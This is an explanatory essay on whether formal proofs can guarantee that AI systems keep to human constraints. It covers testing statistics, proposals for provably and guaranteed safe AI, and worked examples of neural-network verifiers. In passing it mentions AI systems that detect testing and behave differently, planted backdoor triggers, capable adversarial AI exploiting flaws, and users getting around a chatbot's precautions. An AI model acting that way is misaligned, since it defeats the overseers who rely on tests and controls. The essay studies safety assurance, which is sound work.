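# Whether mathematical proofs about how an AI system thinks could guarantee that it keeps to human constraints

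## What would a mathematical guarantee about an AI system consist of?

A mathematical guarantee about a machine is a proof that the machine satisfies a precisely stated constraint in every situation of a stated kind. Engineers have such proofs for a few pieces of software. One is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took "gargantuan effort" according to *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). Some researchers want the same for artificial intelligence and hold that only a proof can guarantee that an AI system keeps to the limits people set for it. Some versions of this claim also require the proof to cover how the system reasons.

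Suppose a company gives an AI assistant access to its email and customer database, with the rule that it must never send a customer's record outside the company. Any employee would understand this rule, but proving that the assistant follows it requires stating it mathematically. Several quite different statements could express the rule, depending on which part of the assistant the proof is about.

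### A function that nobody wrote

The part of the assistant that composes text is a neural network, which is a long piece of arithmetic. Software turns the text into a list of numbers, and the network passes the list through a stack of layers. In Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, each layer turns an incoming list x into

$$\sigma(Ax + b)$$

Here A is a grid of numbers called weights, b is a list of offsets called biases, and σ is a simple function, often ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The output of one layer is the input of the next. The weights and biases stay fixed after training, so the network as a whole is a function, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. A chatbot's replies vary because the surrounding software picks each next word at random, using scores that the network computes.

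A training program sets a network's weights by starting from arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce errors on a stock of examples. No programmer writes down the rule that the finished network follows, and reading the weights seldom reveals it. Bollig compares two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which simplifies to the larger of the two inputs. The second has the same shape but weights like 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. Given 3 and 2, it returns 3.049; given 4 and 9, it returns 9.026. It seems to approximate the first network, but the weights do not make that obvious.

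Language models have billions of weights and can use odd methods. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A proof about the model's answer, its method or its description of that method would not be a proof about the other two.

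### The statement to be proved

A specification is a mathematical statement of the constraint that a system must satisfy. For a network f it usually has this form: for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) satisfies the property ψ. In symbols,

$$\forall x \in X,\ \psi(f(x))$$

Formal verification means proving such a statement. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a proof covers the entire set of inputs, whereas a test checks only one. The program that attempts the proof is called a verifier. According to *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), it either certifies that the network satisfies the specification or returns a counterexample, which is an input on which the network violates it.

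Bollig's second network is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the specification is that, for any two inputs between 0 and 10, the output lies within 0.1 of the larger one. Both of the pairs above pass, but 10 and 0 give 10.85, which is a counterexample. About 4% of possible pairs fail, all of them ones where the first number is more than about twelve times the second. Someone who tried twenty pairs at random would find no failures nearly half the time.

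If X is narrowed to inputs between 1 and 10, the statement becomes true and the proof is short. On this smaller set, the first two ReLU units never output zero and the remaining unit is either on or off, which leaves two cases. In each case the output is a linear formula, and checking the corners of the region shows that it differs from the larger input by at most 0.07. The proof covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. It does not cover inputs outside X, such as the pair 10 and 0, for which the network still outputs 10.85.

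Researchers judge a verifier by its soundness and completeness. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a violation. A verifier that gives up on every question is sound but useless. Many practical verifiers give up on some questions because, to save time, they compute limits on the network's values that are wider than the true ones. As *FAME* (2026) explains, such a verifier can return "don't know" for a property that holds. This incompleteness doesn't undermine the properties it does prove, because those guarantees depend on soundness.

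Someone still has to write ψ. Bollig gives the example of a classifier that sorts pictures of animals. It is correct if it labels dogs as dogs, but nobody can write down mathematically which grids of pixels show a dog, and anyone who could would hardly need the network. People can write down narrower properties, but these don't establish that the classifier's answers are correct. One is local robustness, which means that a classifier's answer stays the same for all inputs within a small stated distance of a given one. Another is a kind of fairness, which requires that two loan applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision.

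### What testing can establish

A vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different messages of 100 pieces each, which is too many to test. A run of tests without failures still supports an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails at rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so testers who see none can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

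Statisticians call this the rule of three, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the number of trials required: 29 without a failure put the failure rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%.

By the same rule, a million miles without a failure in a self-driving car supports a rate below about three failures per million miles. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and conclude that the rate is "probably" below one per million. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. If the email assistant handles 10,000 messages a day and the company will accept less than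 one leak a year, the testers need about 11 million trials without a leak.

They also need the trials to be independent, and test sets rarely meet that condition. Test prompts are often written in families of variations on one template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family will tend to handle the rest. In an example from Kaur, with ten prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, the effective number of trials falls by a factor of 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 274 independent ones.

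The assumption that the tests resemble use is a more serious problem. A clean result on one distribution of inputs places no limit on the failure rate under another. Kaur shows this by constructing a case where all the failures lie in a region that almost no test inputs but almost all real users' inputs fall into. Dalrymple and colleagues give a milder example for the car, where human drivers grow more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them, so the million miles no longer represent current road conditions. They also recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release and that users got around its precautions within a day. Those users were searching for failures rather than trying inputs at random. A sufficiently capable system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

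Tests are still useful despite these limits, and Kaur argues against people who conclude otherwise. When failures are fairly common, their absence is informative. For deciding whether the failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, 520 prompts without a failure provide 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. Tests also have an advantage over proofs because they run the actual machine, including any hardware faults and forgotten software bugs, while a proof is about a mathematical description of the machine.

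### Outputs, internal computation and actions

A proof about the email assistant could concern what the network outputs, how it computes that output, or what the whole system can do. The rule about customer records becomes a different statement to prove in each case.

A guarantee could apply to the network's outputs. Let x be everything the network receives, including the request and any database entries, and let f(x) be the message it drafts. An obvious specification is that, for every x in X, a message to an outside address contains no text from the record. But a message with the record spelled backwards or translated into French would satisfy this specification and still disclose the record.

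The fairness property suggests a better requirement: for any two inputs in X that differ only in the customer's record, the message to the outside address must be the same, with any random draws held fixed. The message then cannot carry information about the record, however it is encoded. Computer security researchers have long called this property noninterference. It is probably stricter than the company wants, because customers are outside the company too, and the assistant could no longer tell them when their own orders will arrive.

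A proof about the internal computation needs a statement about the numbers passed between the layers. The statement might be that, for every x in X, whenever those numbers represent the recipient as an outsider, the later layers don't use the numbers that represent the record. Writing this as mathematics requires knowing which numbers represent "outsider" and which represent the record. Asking the assistant to explain itself would not help, as the addition example suggests, because its explanation is more output. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the answer by reverse engineering a trained network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is an early attempt at proofs about internal computation, with guarantees about circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task.

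A guarantee could also cover the system around the network, such as the mail server, the permissions and the database software. The specification could be that, for every sequence of requests and every text the network could produce, no message containing a customer's record leaves the company. The proof would hold whatever function f the network computes, because it would depend only on the software between the network and the outside world. This software could include a shield, a component that checks each proposed action against a specification and blocks or replaces those that fail. A shield that inspects messages has to recognise a record even when it is spelled backwards. A more restrictive design avoids this difficulty by giving no route out to any process that has read a record.

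Dropping f makes the proof depend on facts about the company, such as whether a record counts as having left it when the record is in a shared folder or when a colleague forwards the message from home. Dalrymple and colleagues put such facts in a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. Without one, they point out, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, but the rule about customer records concerns where the record ends up.

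### The two claims

The first claim to test is that there can be no guarantee without a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro call their programme of machine-checked safety proofs "the only path" to controllable artificial general intelligence. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2024) also concluded that "we need formal mathematical guarantees". Not everyone who is alarmed about AI holds this view. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* (If Anyone Builds It), part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues against building superintelligence, answers its title with "No" and adds that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle.

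Part of the first claim is true by definition. If a guarantee means no violations anywhere in X, and X is far too large to test exhaustively, then only a proof can provide one. But Dalrymple and colleagues also count a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation as a guarantee, and people accept such bounds for aircraft. So the claim is more than a matter of definition only if proofs are possible for the systems people care about and other evidence cannot support a bound low enough to rely on.

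The second claim is that the proof must describe the system's reasoning, because a system that obeys a rule by luck or habit may stop obeying when circumstances change. This is a strong objection to relying on tests, but a weaker one to relying on a proof about outputs, since such a proof already covers every circumstance in X. The objection then applies only to circumstances that X leaves out.

Most of the leading advocates of proof do not make the second claim. Tegmark and Omohundro write that people could require even inscrutable systems to supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a guarantee about a system that nobody can interpret. For the rule about customer records, a single valid proof about actions that holds for any network inside the system would refute the second claim. Other rules are harder to separate from the system's reasoning.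 Dalrymple and colleagues mention the requirement that an AI never give advice that it believes to be harmful, which nobody can state precisely without a way to read the network's beliefs.

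## Why do some researchers say that only proof can guarantee control?

Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, expect AI systems to face intelligent opponents, such as an AI more capable than its makers or a person who uses such an AI to attack others. Making harmful behaviour rare gives little protection, because an opponent needs only one failure and can choose the conditions. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 2023 result that if training makes an undesired behaviour less likely without removing it, a language model remains vulnerable to prompts that bring it out. They conclude that people need to make the worst harms impossible, and that only mathematics can establish that something is impossible.

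### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument

The argument starts from the fact that no intelligence, however capable, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. For example, no AI will ever find an even prime number larger than 2. Likewise, if engineers prove that no sequence of inputs opens a certain lock without its key, no AI can find such a sequence, as long as the real lock matches its mathematical description.

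People can check a proof without trusting whoever supplied it, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so checking it means reading it through once. Finding it can take an enormous search, because the number of possible strings of symbols grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the proof language Metamath that takes about 300 lines of Python. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the same proposal, compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. An untrusted AI could therefore write both a program and the proof that the program is safe. People would need to understand only the specification and the checker, and they would not let the AI write the checker.

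Tegmark and Omohundro then argue that only a proof is enough. They rely on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, not his better-known incompleteness theorems. By the completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Even the largest computers have only a finite number of states. Tegmark and Omohundro infer from these two facts that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They add that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and will exploit it if the AI is malicious or controlled by a malicious person.

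### Machines that refuse to act without a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want to build what they call provably compliant systems, which are hardware, software, social arrangements or combinations of these that provably meet a formal specification. Proof-carrying code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula's 1998 thesis, is software that can produce a proof that it meets its specification. A provable contract is secure hardware that checks compliance with a specification before it allows a physical action, such as a drone taking off. Other hardware would control who may change the contracts, for example by enforcing a voting procedure.

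They apply the scheme to a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. The safeguards do not depend on the AI having good intentions. The chips in data centres would not execute an uncertified AI program. The design program would not output a molecule without a proof that it was safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety.

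Such a guarantee depends on someone stating "safe for humans" mathematically. Tegmark and Omohundro leave specifications to people, with help from AI. They answer the objection that nobody can yet formalise "don't harm humans" by proposing to start with easier properties. Their examples come mostly from computer security, such as requiring that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. This is a sensible place to start, but it is still far from a specification that would cover the virus.

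### Does a missing proof mean that there is a flaw?

If a finite machine is completely described and there is no proof that it keeps to a constraint, then a violation is possible. This follows from a search that starts with the machine's possible starting states and repeatedly adds every state it can reach from those under any input, until no new ones appear. The search must end because there are only finitely many states. If it finds a forbidden state, the route to that state is a violation; otherwise, the list of states proves that the machine can't reach one. Gödel's completeness theorem alone would not establish this, because it implies only that a statement without a proof is false in some model of the axioms, and that model may be an abstract structure quite unlike the machine.

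The list of possible states can be extremely long. A machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. With 300 bits, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With one gigabyte, the number of states has about 2.4 billion digits. Every true property of such a machine has a proof, but the proof may be too long for anyone to write down.

Some properties have proofs that are much shorter than a check of every case. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers, for example, has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and checking a billion pairs every second would take about 10²² years. But if the circuit works column by column, as people do on paper, each column adds two binary digits and a carry, which makes eight cases. An engineer can check those eight and then show that a row of correct columns gives a correct sum. Tegmark describes a small experiment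 that uses this kind of regularity. He and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers, used an automatic tool to extract a Python program that did what the network had learned, and proved in the verification language Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set.

Engineers may fail to find a proof because the machine has a flaw, because nobody has thought of a short proof that exists, or because every proof is too long to write. The specification may also be stricter than anyone needs, like the rule that would stop the email assistant from telling customers when their own orders will arrive, in which case violating it does no harm. Tegmark and Omohundro's theorem is about cases where no proof exists, but engineers usually know only that they haven't found one.

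The last step, that an existing flaw will be discovered, is weaker still. A lock with a secret 256-bit key has a flaw in the strict sense, because an attacker might guess the key, and nobody can prove that this won't happen. Yet an attacker who had made 10¹⁸ guesses a second since the beginning of the universe would have had less than one chance in 10⁴¹ of success, and people reasonably rely on such keys. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves recommend theoretical cryptography as the pattern for securing hardware. Its proofs typically assume, usually without proof, that certain problems are hard to solve, and they provide very strong evidence of safety by limiting the chance that an attacker with limited computing power will succeed, without showing that success is impossible.

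Tegmark and Omohundro have a better argument, which does not need Gödel. They distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one that people know to be safe. A system could be safe without a proof, but its users would then have to judge it on evidence, and a capable adversary can fake evidence or manipulate beliefs. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. This is a good reason to distrust any evidence that the system under examination can influence, including its own good behaviour in tests, but not evidence that it can't influence, such as an engineer's inspection showing that a computer has no network connection.

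### What would the proofs be about?

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily. They call this expectation controversial. In their proposal, neural networks would discover algorithms and knowledge, AI systems or interpretability tools would turn these discoveries into ordinary code with proofs, and people would run that code.

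They argue that this need not reduce performance. Networks excel at learning because a training program can improve them through many small adjustments, whereas a search through all possible Python programs can't proceed gradually in this way. Once trained, a network is only one of many ways to do fast parallel computation. The addition experiment is consistent with this argument, but people have known how to program addition since the first computers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about conversation or translation, where no handwritten program performs as well as a trained network.

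This plan uses interpretability to build a replacement for the network, and the proof is about the replacement. The proof doesn't cover the original network unless someone also proves that the two always behave alike. Where no replacement exists, the plan falls back on the proof about each recommended action, so neither route requires a proof about how a network reasons.

### A broader definition of a guarantee

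In 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers, including Dalrymple, Russell and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, in a paper on a wider family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI. The paper defines such a system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier produces from a specification and a world model. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to show that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The world model has to cover every potential future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible.

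One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins and to accept beneficial ones. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and the verifier establishes that the risk of harmful use is below a set bound for each order. Building that world model is the hardest part. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares such proposals to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

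The guarantee can be weaker than a proof that nothing will ever go wrong. Nora Ammann, one of the coauthors, gives examples in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. An absolute proof might show that two subsystems never operate at the same time. A proof of a bound might show that the chance of a subsystem exceeding 15°C is at most 1%. The weakest form is an estimate that provably approaches the right answer as the computer runs longer.

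That last kind deserves some suspicion. A program that tests all 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 word-pieces will eventually find any failure, so its estimate converges, but if it finds none in the first trillion messages, there could still be almost any number among the rest. Dalrymple and colleagues seem to recognise this problem. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at 1 and eventual coverage of every input at 6. For strong guarantees they ask for at least level 8, where a formula gives the share of possibilities still unexamined after a finite time. Level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and an absolute proof is the case where that bound is zero.

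Ammann also rejects the idea that the approach promises "100% safety". She thinks it suits domains that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not think it is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. The approach aims to contain a powerful system while still getting useful work out of it, and does not try to shape the system's goals, intentions or thoughts.

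Dalrymple and colleagues mention another route, in which interpretability tools would extract the rules by which an AI chooses its actions. People could then prove things about those rules directly, without a separate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be harder, because a way of acting can be more complex than the world it acts in. For example, nobody can explain on one page how to play chess well, even though the rules of the game fit on one. The researchers leave open which route is easier in a given domain.

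### The case against relying on tests

Use may not resemble the tests, and powerful AI will help to create situations without precedent. Dalrymple and colleagues also worry that testers will stop when they run out of time or ideas, and that an attacker who is better at finding failures may discover what they missed. Someone could also have planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and made it as hard to find as a code is to break. A verifier would probably not find the trigger either, but a sound one would not certify the model, whereas a clean set of tests would make the model seem safe.

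These researchers cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for the value of understanding what one builds, but weaker evidence for the value of formal proof, because the engineers used physical theory and calculation rather than machine-checked proofs.

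Theory can also make tests more informative. If two detectors each miss one dangerous input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both miss only one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that such reasoning could apply to several AI models that screen the same inputs. But if the models learned from similar data, their failures may not be independent. One trick, which an attacker would look for, may fool them all, and the combined miss rate could stay near one in a thousand.

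These researchers argue that tests alone cannot give enough confidence once an AI is as dangerous as a nuclear plant or an airliner. They still recommend using cheap tests now, then adding stronger guarantees where researchers can obtain them.

### Russell's and Bengio's versions

In his talk, Russell compares making today's AI safe to being handed an alien spaceship and told to make its contents safe for humanity. He would rather build systems that are safe by construction, from parts that engineers understand. One candidate is the assistance game, a mathematical problem in which a machine must serve a person's interests while uncertain what they are. A machine that solves it defers to the person and lets the person switch it off, and Russell thinks that, under certain assumptions, researchers can prove that people will be happy with the result. This comes closer than the other proposals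 to a proof about how a system reasons, since the theorem concerns the problem that the machine is solving. But the theorem applies only to machines built to solve that problem, which excludes language models trained to imitate text, and Russell concedes that nothing can yet replace ChatGPT.

Russell asks for less from regulation. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told the US Senate that "safe" is too general and ill-defined a requirement, but that governments could at least demand proofs that a system will not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. He calls such proofs necessary but not sufficient for safety. Some of these red lines would be much harder to enforce than others. Controls on what a program can send and run might prevent it from copying itself, whatever it is thinking, but they cannot settle whether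 a sentence is true, and defamation depends on that.

Bengio has worked on probabilistic guarantees. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and Cohen (2024) study a check that would run whenever an AI is about to act. The checker considers many theories of how the world works, weights each by how well it fits the data, and uses each to calculate the probability that the action will cause harm. Suppose three theories have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the probabilities of harm under them are 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The weighted average is about 2.4%, but the real risk is 20% if the third theory is true. The highest of the three predictions is a safe upper limit on the risk, provided that one of the three theories is true.

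With a great many theories, though, some far-fetched one will predict disaster for almost any action, and a checker that acted on such predictions would block almost everything. Ignoring the third theory in the example lowers the limit from 20% to 1% but leaves a 10% chance that the limit is wrong. Bengio and Cohen acknowledge this trade-off in their own results, where the bounds hold only with some probability and tighter bounds are less likely to hold.

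### Confidence without complete proof

The industries that these researchers cite as examples don't require complete proofs either. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug regulation, under which a company must prove to the US Food and Drug Administration that a product meets safety standards. That proof consists largely of clinical trials, which test the product on a sample of patients. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain side effect, the result supports a rate below about one in 1,000, by the rule of three. Russell's favourite comparison is aviation, and in his talk an imaginary regulator asks for proof that an aircraft is safe "with very high probability". He used the comparison again in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development to gain time for safety work. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати,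 а сертифікувати* (2026) ("Don't slow down, certify"), which summarises a *Guardian* article, Russell replied that a new aircraft enters service only when it has passed all its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year.

Tegmark's policy proposal is milder than the title of his paper with Omohundro. He would outlaw artificial general intelligence unless it has provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least". A system could meet the second standard without any proof that harm is impossible.

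A serious objection to comparing AI systems with drugs and aircraft is that failure rates from ordinary use can mislead badly when there is an opponent. They are informative about drugs and aircraft because a drug does not behave better during its trial and nobody chooses the gusts that hit a wing. But a filter that misses one message in a million gives no protection against an attacker who finds that message and sends it every day. Regulators would need a limit on the worst case, or on the chance that an attacker with given resources succeeds. This is a strong reason to want mathematical analysis of AI systems, but the analysis could be good enough even if it yielded a probability rather than a certainty.

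Even a perfect proof controls only the systems that have one. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to develop formally verified software but does not think it can replace other safety work, partly because building such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a global standard under which powerful chips would not run any program without a proof. This would require an international agreement at least as demanding as the treaties others propose to slow AI development. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. According to Gowers (2026) in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Tsimerman readily admits that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than a better theoretical foundation would, especially in the short term.

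## How does a verifier prove something about a neural network?

Certifying a neural network requires a program that can find the proofs. This is possible for ReLU networks because they consist of simple parts. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, returning zero. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network reduces to one linear formula, and a computer can quickly find the largest value that formula takes over a box of inputs. The problem is difficult because there are so many possible combinations of states.

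A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how the main methods deal with this:

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad f(x) = p - q$$

Suppose the specification is that f(x) ≤ 0.5 for every x between −1 and 1. The network satisfies it. The output stays at 0 until x reaches 0, rises with x to 0.5, and then stays at 0.5 because p and q increase by equal amounts. A person can see this from a sketch, but a verifier needs a procedure that also works for networks with thousands of ReLUs, which can't be sketched.

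### Searching for a counterexample

The most direct method is to check every combination of states. If p and q are both off, the output is 0. If p is on and q is off, x lies between 0 and 0.5, and the output is x. If both are on, the output is x − (x − 0.5), which is 0.5. The remaining combination, with p off and q on, is impossible because x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.5. The output therefore never exceeds 0.5, so the property holds.

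This method is sound and complete, but it may have to check up to 2ⁿ combinations for n ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids checking most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for deciding whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. Simplex gives every variable a trial value, then repairs the violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as two variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repairs these violations along with the others.

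Suppose the question is whether f can reach 0.6. In a simplified run, every variable starts at zero, and Reluplex raises p to 0.6 to meet the target. It then raises x to 0.6 so that p agrees with its input. This makes the input of q 0.1, so q has to rise to 0.1, which lowers f to 0.5, and p has to rise again. Each repair makes another one necessary. In the experiments, after five repairs to the same ReLU, Reluplex split the problem into two cases. If p is off, f can't be positive. If p is on, then p equals x, and since q is never negative, x must be at least 0.6. The input of q is then at least 0.1, so q is on and f is exactly 0.5, which contradicts the target. One split was enough because the limits on x determined the state of q. The same argument rules out every target above 0.5.

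Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of states. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. For one property, Reluplex completed the proof for 41 of the networks with about 37,000 splits each, taking 2.7 hours per network on average. It ran out of time on the other four. On eight simpler questions it needed at most 93 seconds each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, answered three of these within a second or so without splitting, but reached the four-hour limit on the other five, where it had to split.

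Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, adds up how far each ReLU's output is from the value its input should produce, and tries to reduce this total to zero. If it succeeds while meeting all the other constraints, it has found a counterexample. If the total can't reach zero in any of the possible cases, no counterexample exists.

### Switches as whole numbers

A general-purpose optimiser can also handle the cases if each ReLU's state becomes a number d, equal to 1 for on and 0 for off. Let z be the ReLU's input, y its output, and l and u limits on z, with l below zero and u above. Four inequalities describe the ReLU:

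$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,d, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1 - d)$$

The constraints force y to equal z when d = 1 and to be zero when d = 0. Maximising f under such constraints is a mixed-integer program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

The solver first ignores that requirement and lets d take any value from 0 to 1. The constraints for p, where l = −1 and u = 1, then allow any value up to (x + 1)/2. The maximum of f in this relaxed problem is 0.75, at x = 0.5 with d = 0.75 for p. No actual input produces this output, but the relaxed problem includes every actual input, so 0.75 is a sound upper limit. The solver then completes the proof by trying d = 0, where f is at most 0, and d = 1, where f is at most 0.5.

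The relaxed maximum depends heavily on the limits l and u. With loose limits of −10 and 10 for the input of p, it would be 5.25 instead of 0.75. For this reason, α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's 2026 competition, uses mixed-integer programming only on smaller networks and first computes tight limits by other means (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

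### Intervals and zonotopes

A verifier needs the least computation to get such limits when it passes whole sets of inputs through the network at once. In abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, the verifier replaces the exact set of values that a layer can produce with a simpler shape that contains it. If the property holds for the whole shape, it holds for every value the layer can produce.

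The simplest shape is a box, with one interval per unit. For a layer that computes Wx + b, with inputs between l and u, the new limits are

$$l' = W^{+} l + W^{-} u + b, \qquad u' = W^{+} u + W^{-} l + b$$

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. In the example, x between −1 and 1 puts p between 0 and 1. The input of q lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so q lies between 0 and 0.5. The largest possible difference is 1 − 0, so intervals prove only that f ≤ 1.

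This limit is sound but loose, because p is 1 only when x is 1, while q is 0 only when x is at most 0.5. Intervals lose the information that p and q depend on the same x. This looseness compounds from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* reports experiments that replaced a more precise method with intervals in parts of some image classifiers. The final limits moved by about 4 to 6 in a four-layer network and by 750 to 800 in a six-layer one.

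A zonotope is a shape that keeps some of the lost information. The verifier writes each value as a centre plus multiples of symbols that range from −1 to 1, and different units can share a symbol. Let ε₁ stand for the input x. The bend in each ReLU needs a new symbol of its own, which gives

$$p = 0.25 + 0.5\,\varepsilon_1 + 0.25\,\varepsilon_2, \qquad q = 0.0625 + 0.25\,\varepsilon_1 + 0.1875\,\varepsilon_3$$

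Subtracting q from p cancels half of the ε₁ term, so the difference can be at most 0.875. That is better than 1, but still not a proof. Some verifiers mix shapes. For example, nnenum switches between coarse zonotopes and slower, more accurate sets as the problem requires.

### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method for propagating linear bounds, encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph over its range. The lower line passes through the origin with any slope from 0 to 1. For the example,

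$$p \le \frac{x + 1}{2}, \qquad q \ge a\,(x - 0.5)$$

where the verifier may choose the slope a. CROWN works backwards from the output. Since f adds p and subtracts q, an upper limit on f needs the upper line for p and the lower line for q:

$$f(x) \le \frac{x + 1}{2} - a\,(x - 0.5) = (0.5 - a)\,x + 0.5 + 0.5\,a$$

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats this substitution layer by layer until it has a single linear formula in the original input x. The effects of x through different paths in the network can then cancel.

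The limit on f depends heavily on the slope a. With a = 0 it is 1, no better than with intervals, and with a = 1 it is 1.5. The best choice is a = 0.5, which makes the x terms cancel and leaves 0.75. The zonotope's 0.875 corresponds to a = 0.25. An extended version called α-CROWN tunes a separate slope for every ReLU through many small adjustments, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so stopping the tuning early can make the bound less precise but not unsound.

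The relaxed mixed-integer program also gives a limit of 0.75, and no choice of slope can improve it. At x = 0.5, p is 0.5 but its upper line is at 0.75. A method that bounds each ReLU separately can't remove this gap.

Linear bounds take far less computation than going through the cases, but they use a lot of memory. In an example from *Scaling Neural Network Verification*, the weights of a single hidden layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes. Computing linear bounds for 2,048 inputs at once on such a network took nearly 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory each needed.

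### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each again. In the example, it splits at x = 0, where p switches. To the left of 0, both ReLUs are off and f is 0. To the right, p equals x exactly, so the gap above its graph disappears. The verifier can now choose a = 1 for q:

$$f(x) \le x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$$

Both cases satisfy the specification, so the proof is finished. The verifier did not need to determine whether q was on or off. This procedure, called branch and bound, makes an incomplete method complete given enough time, because the bounds can be exact once every ReLU has a fixed state.

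Good bounds make splitting much more effective. With intervals alone, the verifier would need one piece for everything up to x = 0.5 and 50 pieces for the rest to prove that f ≤ 0.51, and no finite number of pieces would prove that f ≤ 0.5.

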